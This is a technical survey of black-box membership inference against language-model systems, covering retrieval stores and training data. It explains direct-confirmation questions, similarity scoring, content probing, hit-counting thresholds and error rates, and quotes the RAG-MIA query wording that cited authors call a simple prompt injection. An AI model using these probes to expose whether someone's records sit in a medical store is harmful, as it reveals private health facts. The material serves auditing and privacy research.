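# Black-box membership signals in language-model systems: direct confirmation, similarity scoring and content probing

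## What membership means and what an outsider can observe

Membership inference means deciding, from a machine-learning system's behavior alone, whether a given item belongs to a collection of data that the system uses. The person running the test has the item but cannot see the collection. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, trace the idea to genomics, where Homer and colleagues showed that published summary statistics could reveal whether a particular genome was in the underlying database. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, applied the idea to machine learning and asked whether a model's training data included a particular record.

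Membership in a language-model system can mean that a text is in the model's training data, or that it is in a document store the system consults when someone asks it a question. Consulting a store in this way is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, uses the same term for both kinds of membership.

An invented document shows the difference:

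> Thirty-seven patients with chronic migraine took 40 mg of velartine once a day for twelve weeks. Most had fewer attacks. Two patients reported an unusual side effect. For several days they could smell everything except coffee.

Suppose a developer had included this invented drug trial report in a model's training data. Training would have slightly adjusted the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the report's wording slightly more probable. The model would have no copy of the report to look up afterwards, only that small adjustment mixed in with the adjustments from every other text.

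Suppose a hospital adds the report to its assistant's document store. The model's weights do not change. The store holds the full report, and the model reads it whenever it is retrieved for a question. Deleting the file from the store ends its membership immediately, whereas deleting a text from an old training set does not change a model that has already learned from it.

It can be hard to tell whether a text is in a RAG system's retrieval store or in its model's training data. A correct answer about the smell of coffee, for example, might come from either the store or the model's weights. *S-RAG* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which presents an audit for people who suspect that a RAG system is using their data, lists separating the two influences among the main difficulties. Near-copies add to the uncertainty, since a press release containing the same facts could support the same answers.

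### Who runs such tests, and what a positive result reveals

Most of the literature describes attacks by an intruder. In a medical example from Shokri and colleagues, a model is trained on the records of patients with a certain disease, so finding out that a particular person's record was among them reveals that the person has the disease. The same reasoning applies to a retrieval store. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Generating Is Believing* that a match in a medical RAG system may expose somebody's disease history. The intruder already has the record, which may be harmless by itself, such as a prescription or a blood-pressure reading, and learns the diagnosis from the record's membership.

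Data owners can use the same kind of test to find out whether a system holds their text. *Mask-based Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Liu, Zhang and Long, 2025) describes a trend towards putting copyrighted text into stores instead of training on it. One example is SILO, a framework that trains its model on low-risk text, such as public-domain works, and keeps riskier material in the store. A journal that suspects a commercial assistant of answering from its articles could test the assistant with the trial report. *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?* (Anderson, Amit and Goldsteen, 2024) suggests that the result could serve as proof in a legal action. The result would be evidence that the system holds the text, but querying the system cannot establish how the text got there or whether a licence covers it.

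Auditors also test for membership. Zeng and colleagues appeal to the European Union's data-protection regulation, which gives people a right to know how others process their data. Developers also test their own models, and Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, call membership inference by far the most common technique for auditing what a model leaks. An intruder, a publisher and an auditor may well send the same queries, but they can tolerate different mistakes. An intruder searching thousands of records can tolerate missing most of them, while a publisher about to sue must avoid a false match.

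### What happens between the question and the answer

Somebody types into the hospital's assistant: "What side effects did the velartine trial report?" Part of the work took place long before.

When the hospital set up the store, software cut every document into chunks. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a chunk that is too large buries its central point, while one that is too small breaks up the meaning. The short report above fits into a single chunk, but a thirty-page version would become dozens, perhaps with the dose in one and the side effect in another. An embedding model then turned each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts on similar subjects close together. Anderson and colleagues used a model that gives 384 numbers per passage. The vectors went into a database along with the original text.

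When a question *q* arrives, the system turns it into a vector in the same way and retrieves the *k* chunks *d* in the store *D* with the highest similarity sim(*q*, *d*), which is often the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The number *k* is small. Anderson and colleagues use 4 in their experiments, and Li and colleagues use 5. Some systems also reword the question before the search, or re-rank the chunks with a second, slower model before choosing the final few. *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, 2025) includes the rewording step in its model of a typical system.

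The system then builds a prompt by pasting the chunks into a template, usually under a heading such as "Context", and adding the user's question and an instruction to answer from the context. The language model receives the prompt as a single text and generates an answer, using both the chunks and what it learned in training.

The outsider sees two things in this whole sequence, the question as typed and the answer as returned. The chunks, their similarity scores, the template, the value of *k* and any rewording of the question all stay hidden. (Some assistants do display the passages they retrieved. Liu and colleagues assume one that does not, since otherwise there would be little left to infer.)

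The report can influence the answer only if the retriever fetches it. If the search returns four other migraine papers instead, the assistant will answer as though the report were absent. A negative result in any test of a store therefore does not show whether the document is missing or the search passed over it. Researchers who build their own test systems can measure retrieval recall, which is how often the system fetches the target document when the store contains it, but an outsider cannot.

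### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, define membership inference on a document store as a game. A referee flips a fair coin to decide whether to pick a document from inside or outside the store. The tester receives the document, sees how the system answers a query, and guesses whether the document came from the store. Blind guessing is right half the time. The store keeps membership private if no practical tester's probability of guessing correctly differs from one half by more than a negligible amount. Carlini and colleagues use much the same game for training data.

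Winning more than half the time is a crude measure because it combines two kinds of error. Suppose a tester tries 100 documents that are in the store (members) and 100 that are not (non-members), and the test labels 60 of the members and 5 of the non-members as members. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members labeled as members, here 60%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members labeled as members, here 5%.

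A false-positive rate of five per cent can still make most flags false when few of the documents checked are members. If an auditor checks 1,000 documents and the store holds only 10 of them, the test will flag about 50 of the 990 non-members and, at the same TPR, 6 of the members, so nearly nine in ten flags are false.

Many tests produce a score instead of a yes or no, and both rates then depend on the threshold the tester sets. The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores are no better than chance at telling the two apart, and 1 means every member scores higher than every non-member.

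Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on averages of this kind. Their example is a very simple test that labels an image as a member when an image classifier's error on it is low. On equal numbers of members and non-members, the test was right 60% of the time. Yet among the 1% of images with the lowest error, which should be the most likely members, it was right only 48% of the time, and at an FPR of 0.1% it identified no members at all. The test was good at recognising non-members but useless for identifying members, which is what somebody would want it for. This is why many papers also report the TPR at a fixed low FPR, typically 1% or 5%.

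### What text-only access takes away

How much a tester can do depends on what the system returns. With black-box access, the tester sends queries and sees only the text of the answers. With gray-box access, the tester also sees the probabilities that the model assigned to its tokens (the words and word fragments it reads and writes), or controls some setting of the system. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, also use access to token probabilities to distinguish the two.

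Papers use these labels inconsistently, which can make a method look better than it is. The "black box" of Shokri and colleagues returned a probability for every class it could predict. Zeng and colleagues describe their audit as strictly black-box, but it needs access to token probabilities. Li and colleagues also assume this access. Under the definitions above, all three are gray-box. Wu and Cao criticize some work for claiming the stricter setting while using the looser one, but they use "gray-box" to mean that the tester knows part of the training data.

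The probabilities matter because the classic tests for training data consist of little else. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. For a text of *L* tokens, the average log-likelihood is

LL(*x*) = (1/*L*) × [log *p*(*x*₁) + log *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) + … + log *p*(*x*_L | *x*₁, …, *x*_{L−1})]

and the model's loss on the text is the same number with the sign reversed. Training pushes the loss down on the training texts. So the tester feeds in the trial report and looks at, for instance, how probable the model finds "coffee" after "they could not smell". If the loss over the whole report is unusually low, the report was probably in the training data. Refinements look only at the least probable tokens, or compare the loss with that on slightly altered versions of the text.

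Such a test fails against a text-only system because the tester never receives the token probabilities. This is now normal for commercial models. Microsoft's documentation says that OpenAI's reasoning models do not support token log-probabilities. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a page on using Claude through OpenAI's software, says the corresponding field is always empty. On Google's developer forum, a reply to J_Kvt's thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* says that the 3.X models no longer return them and that this is intended. A tester can try to rebuild the probabilities by asking for the next word many times and counting the replies, as Niu and colleagues do, but this takes a great many queries.

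Even if a system returns its probabilities, loss-based tests are poorly suited to a document store, because the model was not trained on the store and so has no lowered loss on its text. Li and colleagues ran four such tests against RAG systems built on five language models, with two sets of questions and answers as the stored text. The AUC was between 0.485 and 0.576, which is close to guessing. Asking the same systems whether they had the text gave an AUC between 0.76 and 0.85, so their written answers about the retrieved text did reveal membership.

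Loss-based tests have only a weak signal even for training data, which they were designed to detect. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters to give one of the strongest known tests the best possible conditions. That test compares the loss on a text with the loss in many similar models, some of which trained on the text and some of which did not. Against models that had made one pass over their training data, as is common in large training runs, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699. When a small model made two passes over half as much data, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Earlier papers had reported figures around 0.8, but Hayes and colleagues discount these because the non-members were newer texts than the members, so a test could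 succeed by telling new writing from old. The models in the study are far smaller than commercial ones, and the result may not transfer, but it suggests that a single training pass over a text leaves little trace of it in the model, whereas a retrieved document is in the model's context in full.

### Three families of signal

A tester who cannot see probabilities has to find the evidence in the wording of the answers. *E-MIA* (Guan, Zhuo and colleagues, May 2026) sorts the existing tests of RAG stores into three classes by where that evidence comes from.

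In direct confirmation, the tester pastes in the target document (here, the trial report), asks the system whether this text appears in its context, and treats its yes or no answer as the result.

In similarity scoring, an outsider gives the system part of the document, or a question about it, and measures how closely the output matches the rest. If the assistant receives the sentence about the dose and returns something very similar to the sentence about the coffee, the score is high.

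Content probing tests whether the system can supply details that are hard to get from anywhere else. For example, the tester might blank out the number in "thirty-seven patients" and check whether the system can fill it in. Some versions instead alter the query and look at how much the answers change.

Guan and colleagues drew up these classes for stores, but two of them also fit text-only tests of training data quite well. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes quiz-based methods, which are content probing, and methods that sample from the model's output. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) uses a form of similarity scoring. Its test gives the model the opening of a text, collects several continuations and checks them for wording shared with the original. Direct confirmation transfers badly because a model on its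 own has no list of its training texts to check, whereas a RAG system can compare the pasted report with the chunks in its prompt.

Guan and colleagues also argue that the tests trade robustness against feasibility. Similarity scores are easy to obtain from text alone, but a capable model can write a plausible paragraph about a migraine trial it has never seen, so the scores of members and non-members overlap. Content probing separates the two better, but often requires extra assumptions, such as a second model for comparison, control over a setting, or many more queries. Direct confirmation can give a strong signal from a single question, but it is the easiest to recognise and refuse. They use this argument to support their own test, an exam of short factual questions about the document, which they present as a way out of the trade-off. By the definitions above, that exam is itself a form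 of content probing. It uses a separate model to write the questions and, by default, asks the system 28 of them for each document.

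## How answers become a verdict

A tester who asks the hospital's assistant ten questions about the velartine report has to decide from the answers whether the assistant has the report. An assistant that has it will still miss some questions, because the retriever can pass over the right chunk or the model can misread it, and an assistant without it will get some right by guessing.

Two numbers describe how informative such an answer is. The hit rate for members, p1, is the probability of a correct answer when the document is in the collection, and the hit rate for non-members, p0, is the probability when it is not. The same numbers apply to the other families of signal, where a hit is a "yes" in direct confirmation and a score above some cutoff in similarity scoring.

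### Why counting hits is the best rule

Suppose the tester asks *n* questions, the answers are independent of one another, and every question has the same p1 and p0. A particular run of answers with *S* hits has probability p1^*S* × (1 − p1)^(*n* − *S*) if the document is a member, and the same expression with p0 if it is not. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

Λ = (p1/p0)^*S* × ((1 − p1)/(1 − p0))^(*n* − *S*)

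A Λ of 50 means these answers are 50 times as probable from a system that has the document as from one that lacks it.

In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that, among all rules with a given false positive rate (FPR), the one with the highest true positive rate (TPR) classifies the target as a member whenever Λ is above some threshold. Each run of answers that the tester treats as a positive adds its probability under non-membership to the FPR and its probability under membership to the TPR. The tester therefore gets the highest TPR by taking the runs with the highest Λ first and stopping when the FPR reaches its limit.

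Taking logarithms turns this into a rule about counting:

log Λ = *S* log(p1/p0) + (*n* − *S*) log((1 − p1)/(1 − p0))

Changing one miss into a hit raises log Λ by log[p1(1 − p0) / (p0(1 − p1))], which is positive whenever p1 is greater than p0. More hits therefore mean a higher Λ, so a threshold on Λ is equivalent to a threshold on the number of hits. Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Five Queries Are Enough*, use this argument to justify the scoring in their test, MEntA. Carlini and colleagues apply the same lemma to a model's loss on a training example.

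A plain count is best only when the questions are equally informative. Any model might guess that the patients took velartine once a day, but few would guess that they could not smell coffee, so a hit on the coffee question deserves more weight. The formula supplies the weights, but it requires p1 and p0 for each question, which testers rarely know. Replies of "I don't know" also complicate the count. Naseh and colleagues, whose test uses 30 yes/no questions per document, noticed that systems often gave this reply when the document was absent. They subtract a penalty for it, treating it as stronger evidence of non-membership than a wrong answer.

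### Ten questions and a threshold of seven

Suppose each question scores a hit with probability p1 = 0.9 if the target is a member and p0 = 0.2 if it is not. Each hit then multiplies the likelihood ratio Λ by 4.5, and each miss divides it by 8. Six hits out of ten give a Λ of about 2, which is very weak evidence of membership, and seven give 73, so seven is a sensible threshold. With that threshold, the binomial distribution gives a true-positive rate (TPR) of 98.7% and a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.09%.

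If p0 rises to 0.6, as it can when a capable model answers well without the document, the TPR doesn't change, but the FPR jumps to 38%. A hit now multiplies Λ by only 1.5 and a miss divides it by 4, so seven hits give a Λ of 0.27, which is evidence against membership, though the same score was strong evidence for it before. Raising the threshold to nine lowers the FPR to 4.6% and the TPR to 74%. Requiring ten out of ten lowers the FPR to 0.6%, but the test then finds only 35% of the members.

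The other remedy is to ask more questions. How many more depends on the average amount that one question adds to log Λ when the document is a member, a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

*D* = p1 log(p1/p0) + (1 − p1) log((1 − p1)/(1 − p0))

With natural logarithms, *D* is about 1.15 nats per question when p0 is 0.2 and about 0.23 nats when p0 is 0.6. The number of questions needed for a given reliability is roughly proportional to 1/*D*, so the tester needs about five times as many when p0 is 0.6. Fifty questions with a threshold of 40 give a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 0.2%, close to the earlier rates for ten questions.

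A high p1 alone therefore doesn't make a test useful. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same two-rate model to attempts to provoke harmful output from AI models. An evaluator learns nothing about whether a model is safe from a procedure that succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe models.

### Questions about one document rise and fall together

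All of these figures treat answers as independent, but answers to questions about a single document rarely are. If the retriever misses the velartine report for one question, it may well miss it for the next. If the store lacks the report but holds a press release about the same trial, the assistant may still answer nearly every question correctly.

Language-model benchmarks have the same problem when they ask several questions about one passage. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared the usual margin of error with one that allows for such groups. The corrected margin was three times as wide on the reading test DROP, but only 10% wider on another, RACE-H. Survey statisticians express the loss of precision as a design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of questions in a group and ρ is the correlation between them. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect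 gives the number of independent questions that would be equally precise. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions built from each rule, the correlation was about 0.9 and the design effect about 40, so its thousands of questions were equivalent to only about 130 independent ones.

The effective number of questions about one document cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between them, however many there are. At a correlation of 0.2, ten questions are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to fewer than five.

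The effect on the FPR is larger than this suggests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) models grouped questions by giving each group its own hit rate, drawn at random around the average. If the ten-question test follows that model with a correlation of 0.2 and the original average hit rates of 0.9 and 0.2, the TPR falls from 98.7% to 91% and the FPR rises fifty-fold, from 0.09% to 4.5%. Counting hits is still the best rule here, but the binomial formula badly understates its error rates.

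Extra questions may stop helping in practice because their answers are not independent. Naseh and colleagues found that the AUC rose with the number of questions and then levelled off. In their hardest setting, it was 0.927 with 30 questions. Thirty independent questions would give an AUC above 0.99, even with p0 at 0.6.

Asking the same question again helps even less, because it only averages out the randomness in the model's wording. In a worked example from Miller, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no amount of repetition cuts it by more than two thirds.

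### A few answers give only a few scores

Five right-or-wrong answers can produce only six scores, from zero to five, so the strictest usable threshold is five out of five. A non-member reaches it with probability p0^5. If the questions are yes/no and the system is guessing, that is 1 in 32, or 3.1%, so any threshold that can flag something has an FPR above 1%. For a perfect score to keep the FPR at 1% or lower, the tester needs at least ten questions if p0 is 0.6 and at least three if it is 0.2.

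Nguyen and colleagues ran the yes/no test of Naseh and colleagues with five questions per document instead of 30. On SCIDOCS, a collection of scientific papers, with Llama 3.1 generating the answers, the test separated members from non-members quite well, with an AUC of 0.930. The TPR was 75% at 5% FPR but zero at 1% FPR, because too many non-members shared the top score. With 30 questions on the same collection and model, but a different retriever, Naseh and colleagues reported a TPR of 67% at 1% FPR.

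Tied scores can also limit how low the FPR can go, even when the score looks continuous. In an experiment in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020), about 3,500 non-members had a loss of exactly zero, the strongest possible sign of membership, so a test based on loss could not get its FPR below about 33%. A single direct question is the extreme case, because it gives only one TPR and one FPR, and the tester has no threshold to adjust.

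### Where the threshold comes from

The lemma shows that the tester should count hits, but the right threshold depends on p0. The tester has to estimate p0 from a reference set, a group of documents whose membership is known or assumed. For the velartine report, a good reference set would contain other obscure migraine trials that the hospital doesn't hold. If the reference documents have a p0 of 0.2 but the target's p0 is 0.6, the tester will believe that a threshold of seven has an FPR of 0.09% when it is really 38%.

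The verdict also depends on where the tester sets the threshold among the reference scores. *DCMI* (2025), a test that compares a system's answers before and after a small change to the text, sets its threshold at the upper quartile of the reference non-members' scores, so up to a quarter of those non-members can score above it. Claiming a much lower false-positive rate (FPR) requires a large reference set. A test with a true FPR of 1% has a 37% chance of making no mistakes on 100 non-members, and it takes 299 non-members to bring that chance below 5%.

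Even a well-matched reference set can give misleading results. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) re-examined the likelihood-ratio test of Carlini and colleagues on classifiers of images and purchase records. The tester set thresholds using 256 stand-in models trained on the same kind of data as the target, but the FPR on the target still differed from the intended value. When at most 10% of candidates were members, the share of positives that were correct often fell from nearly 100% to a much lower level.

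Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection for training data in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*. An accusation concerns one text, so the relevant FPR is how often a test would wrongly identify that text as training data in models trained without it. This rate cannot be estimated from other texts. They imagine a text that looks like a member in half of all such models, while no reference text ever does. The FPR estimated from the reference texts would then be zero, but the true rate would be 50%. Measuring the true rate would require retraining the model many times without the text, which no outsider can do. The measurement is easier for a document store, since its operator can delete the report and ask the questions again, but an outsider cannot do that either.

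Their alternative must be set up before publication. A news publisher could put a random nine-digit number in each article and later rank it against the other possible numbers by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model was not trained on the article, the real number has no advantage, and its chance of ranking in the top *k* of *N* is at most *k*/*N*. The false positive rate is therefore known by design, but the ranking requires token probabilities.

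### From a positive result to an accusation

As the auditor's check of 1,000 documents showed, the reliability of a positive result depends heavily on π, the share of candidates that are members. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, use this formula for precision, the share of positives that are correct:

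precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

If a test has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 20%, and one candidate in 100 is a member, its precision is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.198), or about 4.6%. The table compares this test with the two versions of the ten-question example, assuming independent answers.

| Test | Half are members | One in 10 | One in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR 98.7%, FPR 0.09% (p0 = 0.2) | 99.9% | 99% | 92% |
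| TPR 95%, FPR 20% | 83% | 35% | 4.6% |
| TPR 98.7%, FPR 38% (p0 = 0.6) | 72% | 22% | 2.5% |

Most published results correspond to the left-hand column. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) criticises nearly the whole literature for testing on equal numbers of members and non-members. In principle, readers can use a published curve of TPR against FPR to calculate results for any other share of members, but most papers plot the curve at a scale that hides the useful values at the low-FPR end.

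The number of hits is also more informative than the verdict. With p0 at 0.2 and one member in every 100 candidates, a document that just passes with seven hits has only a 42% chance of being a member, while one with ten hits is almost certainly a member. For screening many candidates at once, *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) proposes a method that limits the expected share of flagged documents that are not members. It compares each candidate with the scores of non-members and tightens the threshold to account for the number of candidates, so it too depends on a good reference set.

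An accuser works at one strict threshold, so the TPR at 1% FPR matters more than the AUC, which also covers thresholds with an FPR above 50%. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a test that identifies one member in 1,000 with certainty but has an AUC barely above 0.5 because it guesses about everyone else.

The two measures can rank real tests in opposite orders. On TREC-COVID, a collection of papers about COVID-19, again with Llama 3.1, Naseh and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.927 for their 30 questions and 0.850 for Liu and colleagues' masked-word test. At 1% FPR, however, the masked-word test identified 48% of the members, while the 30 questions identified 29%. A publisher preparing a lawsuit would do better with the masked-word test.

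An FPR of 1% is a convention and may not be strict enough. If one candidate in 100 is a member, a positive from the 30 questions at that setting would be right only 23% of the time. Jebreel and colleagues ask for a precision of at least 95% when one candidate in 10 is a member, so the TPR must be at least 171 times the FPR. No test can meet that standard at an FPR of 1%, because the TPR would have to exceed 100%.

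A defendant can also challenge the FPR. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes an auditor who presents a positive result to a judge. The accused company runs the auditor's test on non-members that closely resemble the disputed item, and the test flags many of them as members too.

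## Asking the system directly whether it holds a text

Direct confirmation, the shortest test for the velartine report, takes a single question. Anderson and colleagues call their version RAG-MIA. Their most successful wording is "Does this [target text] appear in the context? Answer with Yes or No."

The text pasted into the message steers the search toward the report, because a query that consists mostly of the report gets a vector close to the report's own. The rest of the message is a question to the model about whatever the search returned. The system only has to answer yes or no, which is usually easier to elicit than any of the stored text.

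### What has to go right

For the system to answer yes correctly, the retriever has to fetch the report, and the model has to recognize that a retrieved chunk matches the pasted text and answer truthfully. For a correct no, there is no report to fetch, so the model only has to recognize that none of the retrieved chunks match and answer truthfully.

Retrieval was the easy part in Anderson and colleagues' experiments. The system fetched between 95.4% and 96.5% of the members, and the wording of the question made almost no difference. But the texts were short. Some were questions from patients, and others were emails, of which the tester pasted at most the first 1,000 characters. A thirty-page trial report pasted whole might not closely match any one of its dozens of chunks.

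A string search can easily match two passages, but the language model has to do so inside a prompt that already contains the pasted text. The template in these experiments printed the user's question both before and after the retrieved chunks. The target text therefore appeared twice even when the store did not hold it, and a third time, between those two copies, when it did. This makes it slightly odd to ask the model whether the text appears in the context. The repetition may well explain some of the wrong answers, although Anderson and colleagues did not test that.

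The template also allowed the model to reply "unanswerable", and about 6% of all replies contained neither a yes nor a no. RAG-MIA counts the texts in these cases as non-members.

### Most errors arise in the answer

Anderson and colleagues took 10,000 texts from each of two collections, HealthCareMagic (medical questions and answers) and the emails of the energy company Enron. They put 8,000 of each into the store and kept 2,000 out. They tried five wordings of the question on three models: Google's Flan-UL2, Meta's Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each result is an average over ten random draws of 500 members and 500 non-members.

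On HealthCareMagic, the best reported results are a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 61% for Flan, 95% and 20% for Llama, and 42% and 10% for Mistral. Retrieval explains little of the error. The search missed about 4% of the members, while Mistral failed to confirm 58% of them. The search also returned an exact copy of a non-member at most once in 2,000 tries, so almost all the false positives were about texts the retriever had not supplied.

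Flan's perfect TPR is less impressive than it looks for the same reason. Flan answered yes for practically every member, including those the search had missed, so some of its answers were probably correct by chance.

The likelihood ratio measures how much an answer changes the odds of membership. A yes from Llama multiplies the odds by 4.75, and a no divides them by 16. A yes from Flan multiplies the odds by only 1.6, but a no is close to conclusive, since hardly any member received one. With these two models, a no is stronger evidence that the system lacks a text than a yes is that it holds one, provided that retrieval works as well as it did here. A publisher preparing a lawsuit needs strong evidence that the system holds the text. Llama's rates match the middle row of the earlier precision table, where only 4.6% of positives were correct when one candidate in 100 was a member.

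### The wording works as a crude threshold

This method has no threshold to adjust. A tester can still shift the balance between the two kinds of error by changing the question, but not in a controlled way. Mistral's cautious result came from a wording that asked for a one-word answer and added "Answer No if you are not sure." The table compares that wording with the plain question, listing the TPR before the FPR.

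| Model | HealthCareMagic, plain | HealthCareMagic, "No if not sure" | Enron, plain | Enron, "No if not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan | 100% / 74% | 100% / 61% | 100% / 56% | 100% / 63% |
| Llama | 95% / 20% | 91% / 25% | 91% / 38% | 78% / 30% |
| Mistral | 97% / 69% | 42% / 10% | 92% / 44% | 61% / 17% |

With the cautious wording, Mistral went from answering yes to most questions to answering no to most. The wording barely affected Flan, and on the medical questions it slightly raised both of Llama's error rates. A tester who changes the wording therefore can't predict the new error rates, and has to measure them on a reference set before relying on the results.

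Token probabilities provide the score that a plain "Yes" or "No" lacks. In the gray-box version of RAG-MIA, the tester sees the probability of the model's "Yes" or "No" and passes it to 40 classifiers trained on documents of known membership. Anderson and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.90 for this version and 0.80 for the plain answers. Flan gained the most. Its written answer was "Yes" for most members and most non-members, but its probabilities separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.99 on HealthCareMagic. At a threshold that flagged no non-members, the test found 85% of the members.

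The true gain is probably larger than these averages suggest. When a test gives a single yes or no, and a tie counts as half a win, the AUC equals (1 + TPR − FPR)/2. For Flan on HealthCareMagic that is about 0.70, not the published 0.81. Across the six combinations of model and dataset, the average is about 0.74, not 0.80. To within rounding, the published values equal the average of the share of yes answers that were right and the share of no answers that were right. The AUC formula produces exactly that average if the answers and true labels are swapped, so they were probably swapped in the calculation.

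Besides the probabilities, the gray-box tester has documents known to be in the store. The classifiers need both these and documents known to be outside it, and an outsider seldom has the first kind.

### A leaning towards yes, or towards no

Survey researchers know that some people agree with whatever a question asserts. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models do the same. Flan's answers look like a clear case, but the habit is not general. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), Braun tried 37,975 variations of questions about legal texts and found that models leaned towards answering no in English. The benchmark's own tests found strong leanings towards yes or no, depending on the model, even in current reasoning models. None of these questions concerned membership, so they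 cannot supply an error rate for RAG-MIA, but they do suggest that a rate measured on one model is a poor guide to the next.

A tester can measure a system's bias towards answering yes by asking about texts that cannot be in its store, such as reports written that morning in the style of the target. If the system says yes to 60% of them, the tester knows to give a yes less weight. Correcting the bias is harder. *Benchmarking LLM Competence* points to methods that estimate a model's bias towards one answer and remove it, but someone who sees only the word "Yes" has no score to adjust. Some later tests ask the same question about a slightly altered copy of the document and compare the two answers.

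The question's purpose is also obvious, because few clinicians would paste in a complete trial report and ask whether the assistant has it. Anderson and colleagues class their own test as a simple form of prompt injection, in which a user's input makes an application do something other than its intended task. An operator can instruct the model to decline such questions.

### Asking about examples in the prompt

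Developers often put a few worked examples into a model's prompt for it to imitate, a technique called in-context learning. If the examples are fixed, they are in the prompt for every request, so the system doesn't need to retrieve them. Asking directly whether a text is among them therefore tests only how the model compares the text with the examples and how it answers.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning*, asked four models "Have you seen this sentence before", followed by the sentence. They ran 500 trials for each setting, each with one sentence from the prompt and one from outside it. They measured the question's advantage, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, so zero is equivalent to guessing and 100% is perfect. With a single example in the prompt, the advantage was 75.0% for the first LLaMA model on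 news articles. On GPT-3.5, the result was close to guessing.

The prompt held only one example, so GPT-3.5 did not fail because the example was hard to find in a long prompt. Using up to six examples made no clear difference to the direct question on any model. Two less direct tests in the same paper did work on GPT-3.5, so the example was influencing its output even though its answer to the question did not show it. The question's wording may have contributed to the failure, because "before" could refer to the prompt, an earlier conversation or training, and the sentences came from public datasets that the models may well have trained on.

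Wen and colleagues repeated the test on four versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023 and early 2024. The direct question became less effective in the newer versions, then recovered somewhat in the latest. An auditor may therefore need to measure the error rates again after an update.

Researchers have since turned to less direct methods here as well. In *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering*, Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot (2026) study systems that retrieve suitable examples for each request. They send the system opening portions of the query text without ever asking whether it has seen the rest.

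The published error rates for the plain question come from older models, the newest being Llama 3 from 2024. A current model would very likely be better at detecting whether two passages match. It might still be biased towards one answer, and it might be more likely to recognise the question and refuse to answer.

### Asking about training data

People also ask chatbots directly whether their training data includes a text. In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023), filed in December 2023 against OpenAI and Microsoft, the writer Julian Sancton and eleven other authors state that ChatGPT, soon after its release, answered "Yes" when asked about Sancton's book *Madhouse at the End of the Earth* and confirmed that the training data included the book. They allege that OpenAI has since adjusted ChatGPT to avoid revealing such details.

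The book may have been in the training data, but ChatGPT's reply is very weak evidence of it. The complaint does not report ChatGPT's replies about books it could not have been trained on, so the false positive rate is unknown. A model trained on reviews of the book, but not the book itself, could have given the same reply.

A model also has no obvious way to determine the answer, since it has no list of its training texts to check. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* warns that ChatGPT may make up an answer to a related question, whether it wrote a particular essay.

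*Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (2023) found that even small models can distinguish sentences they have trained on a few times from new ones, and do so better than people in similar experiments. A text that appears only once in a huge training set leaves a much weaker trace. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) cites earlier work in which detectors of memorised text performed near chance on such sequences. Even when a trace exists, ordinary training does not teach a model to use it to answer truthfully whether it has seen the text.

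Fu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MIA-Tuner*, tried to train models to answer whether a text was in their training data. For chat models, they placed adjustable vectors, called a soft prompt, before the question. They tuned these vectors on texts labelled as members or non-members until the model answered "Yes" for members and "No" for non-members. The method classifies a text by which of the two words is more probable. They report raising the AUC from about 0.7 for earlier tests to about 0.9. The method requires permission to tune the model and access to its probabilities, so an outsider can't use it just by typing a question.

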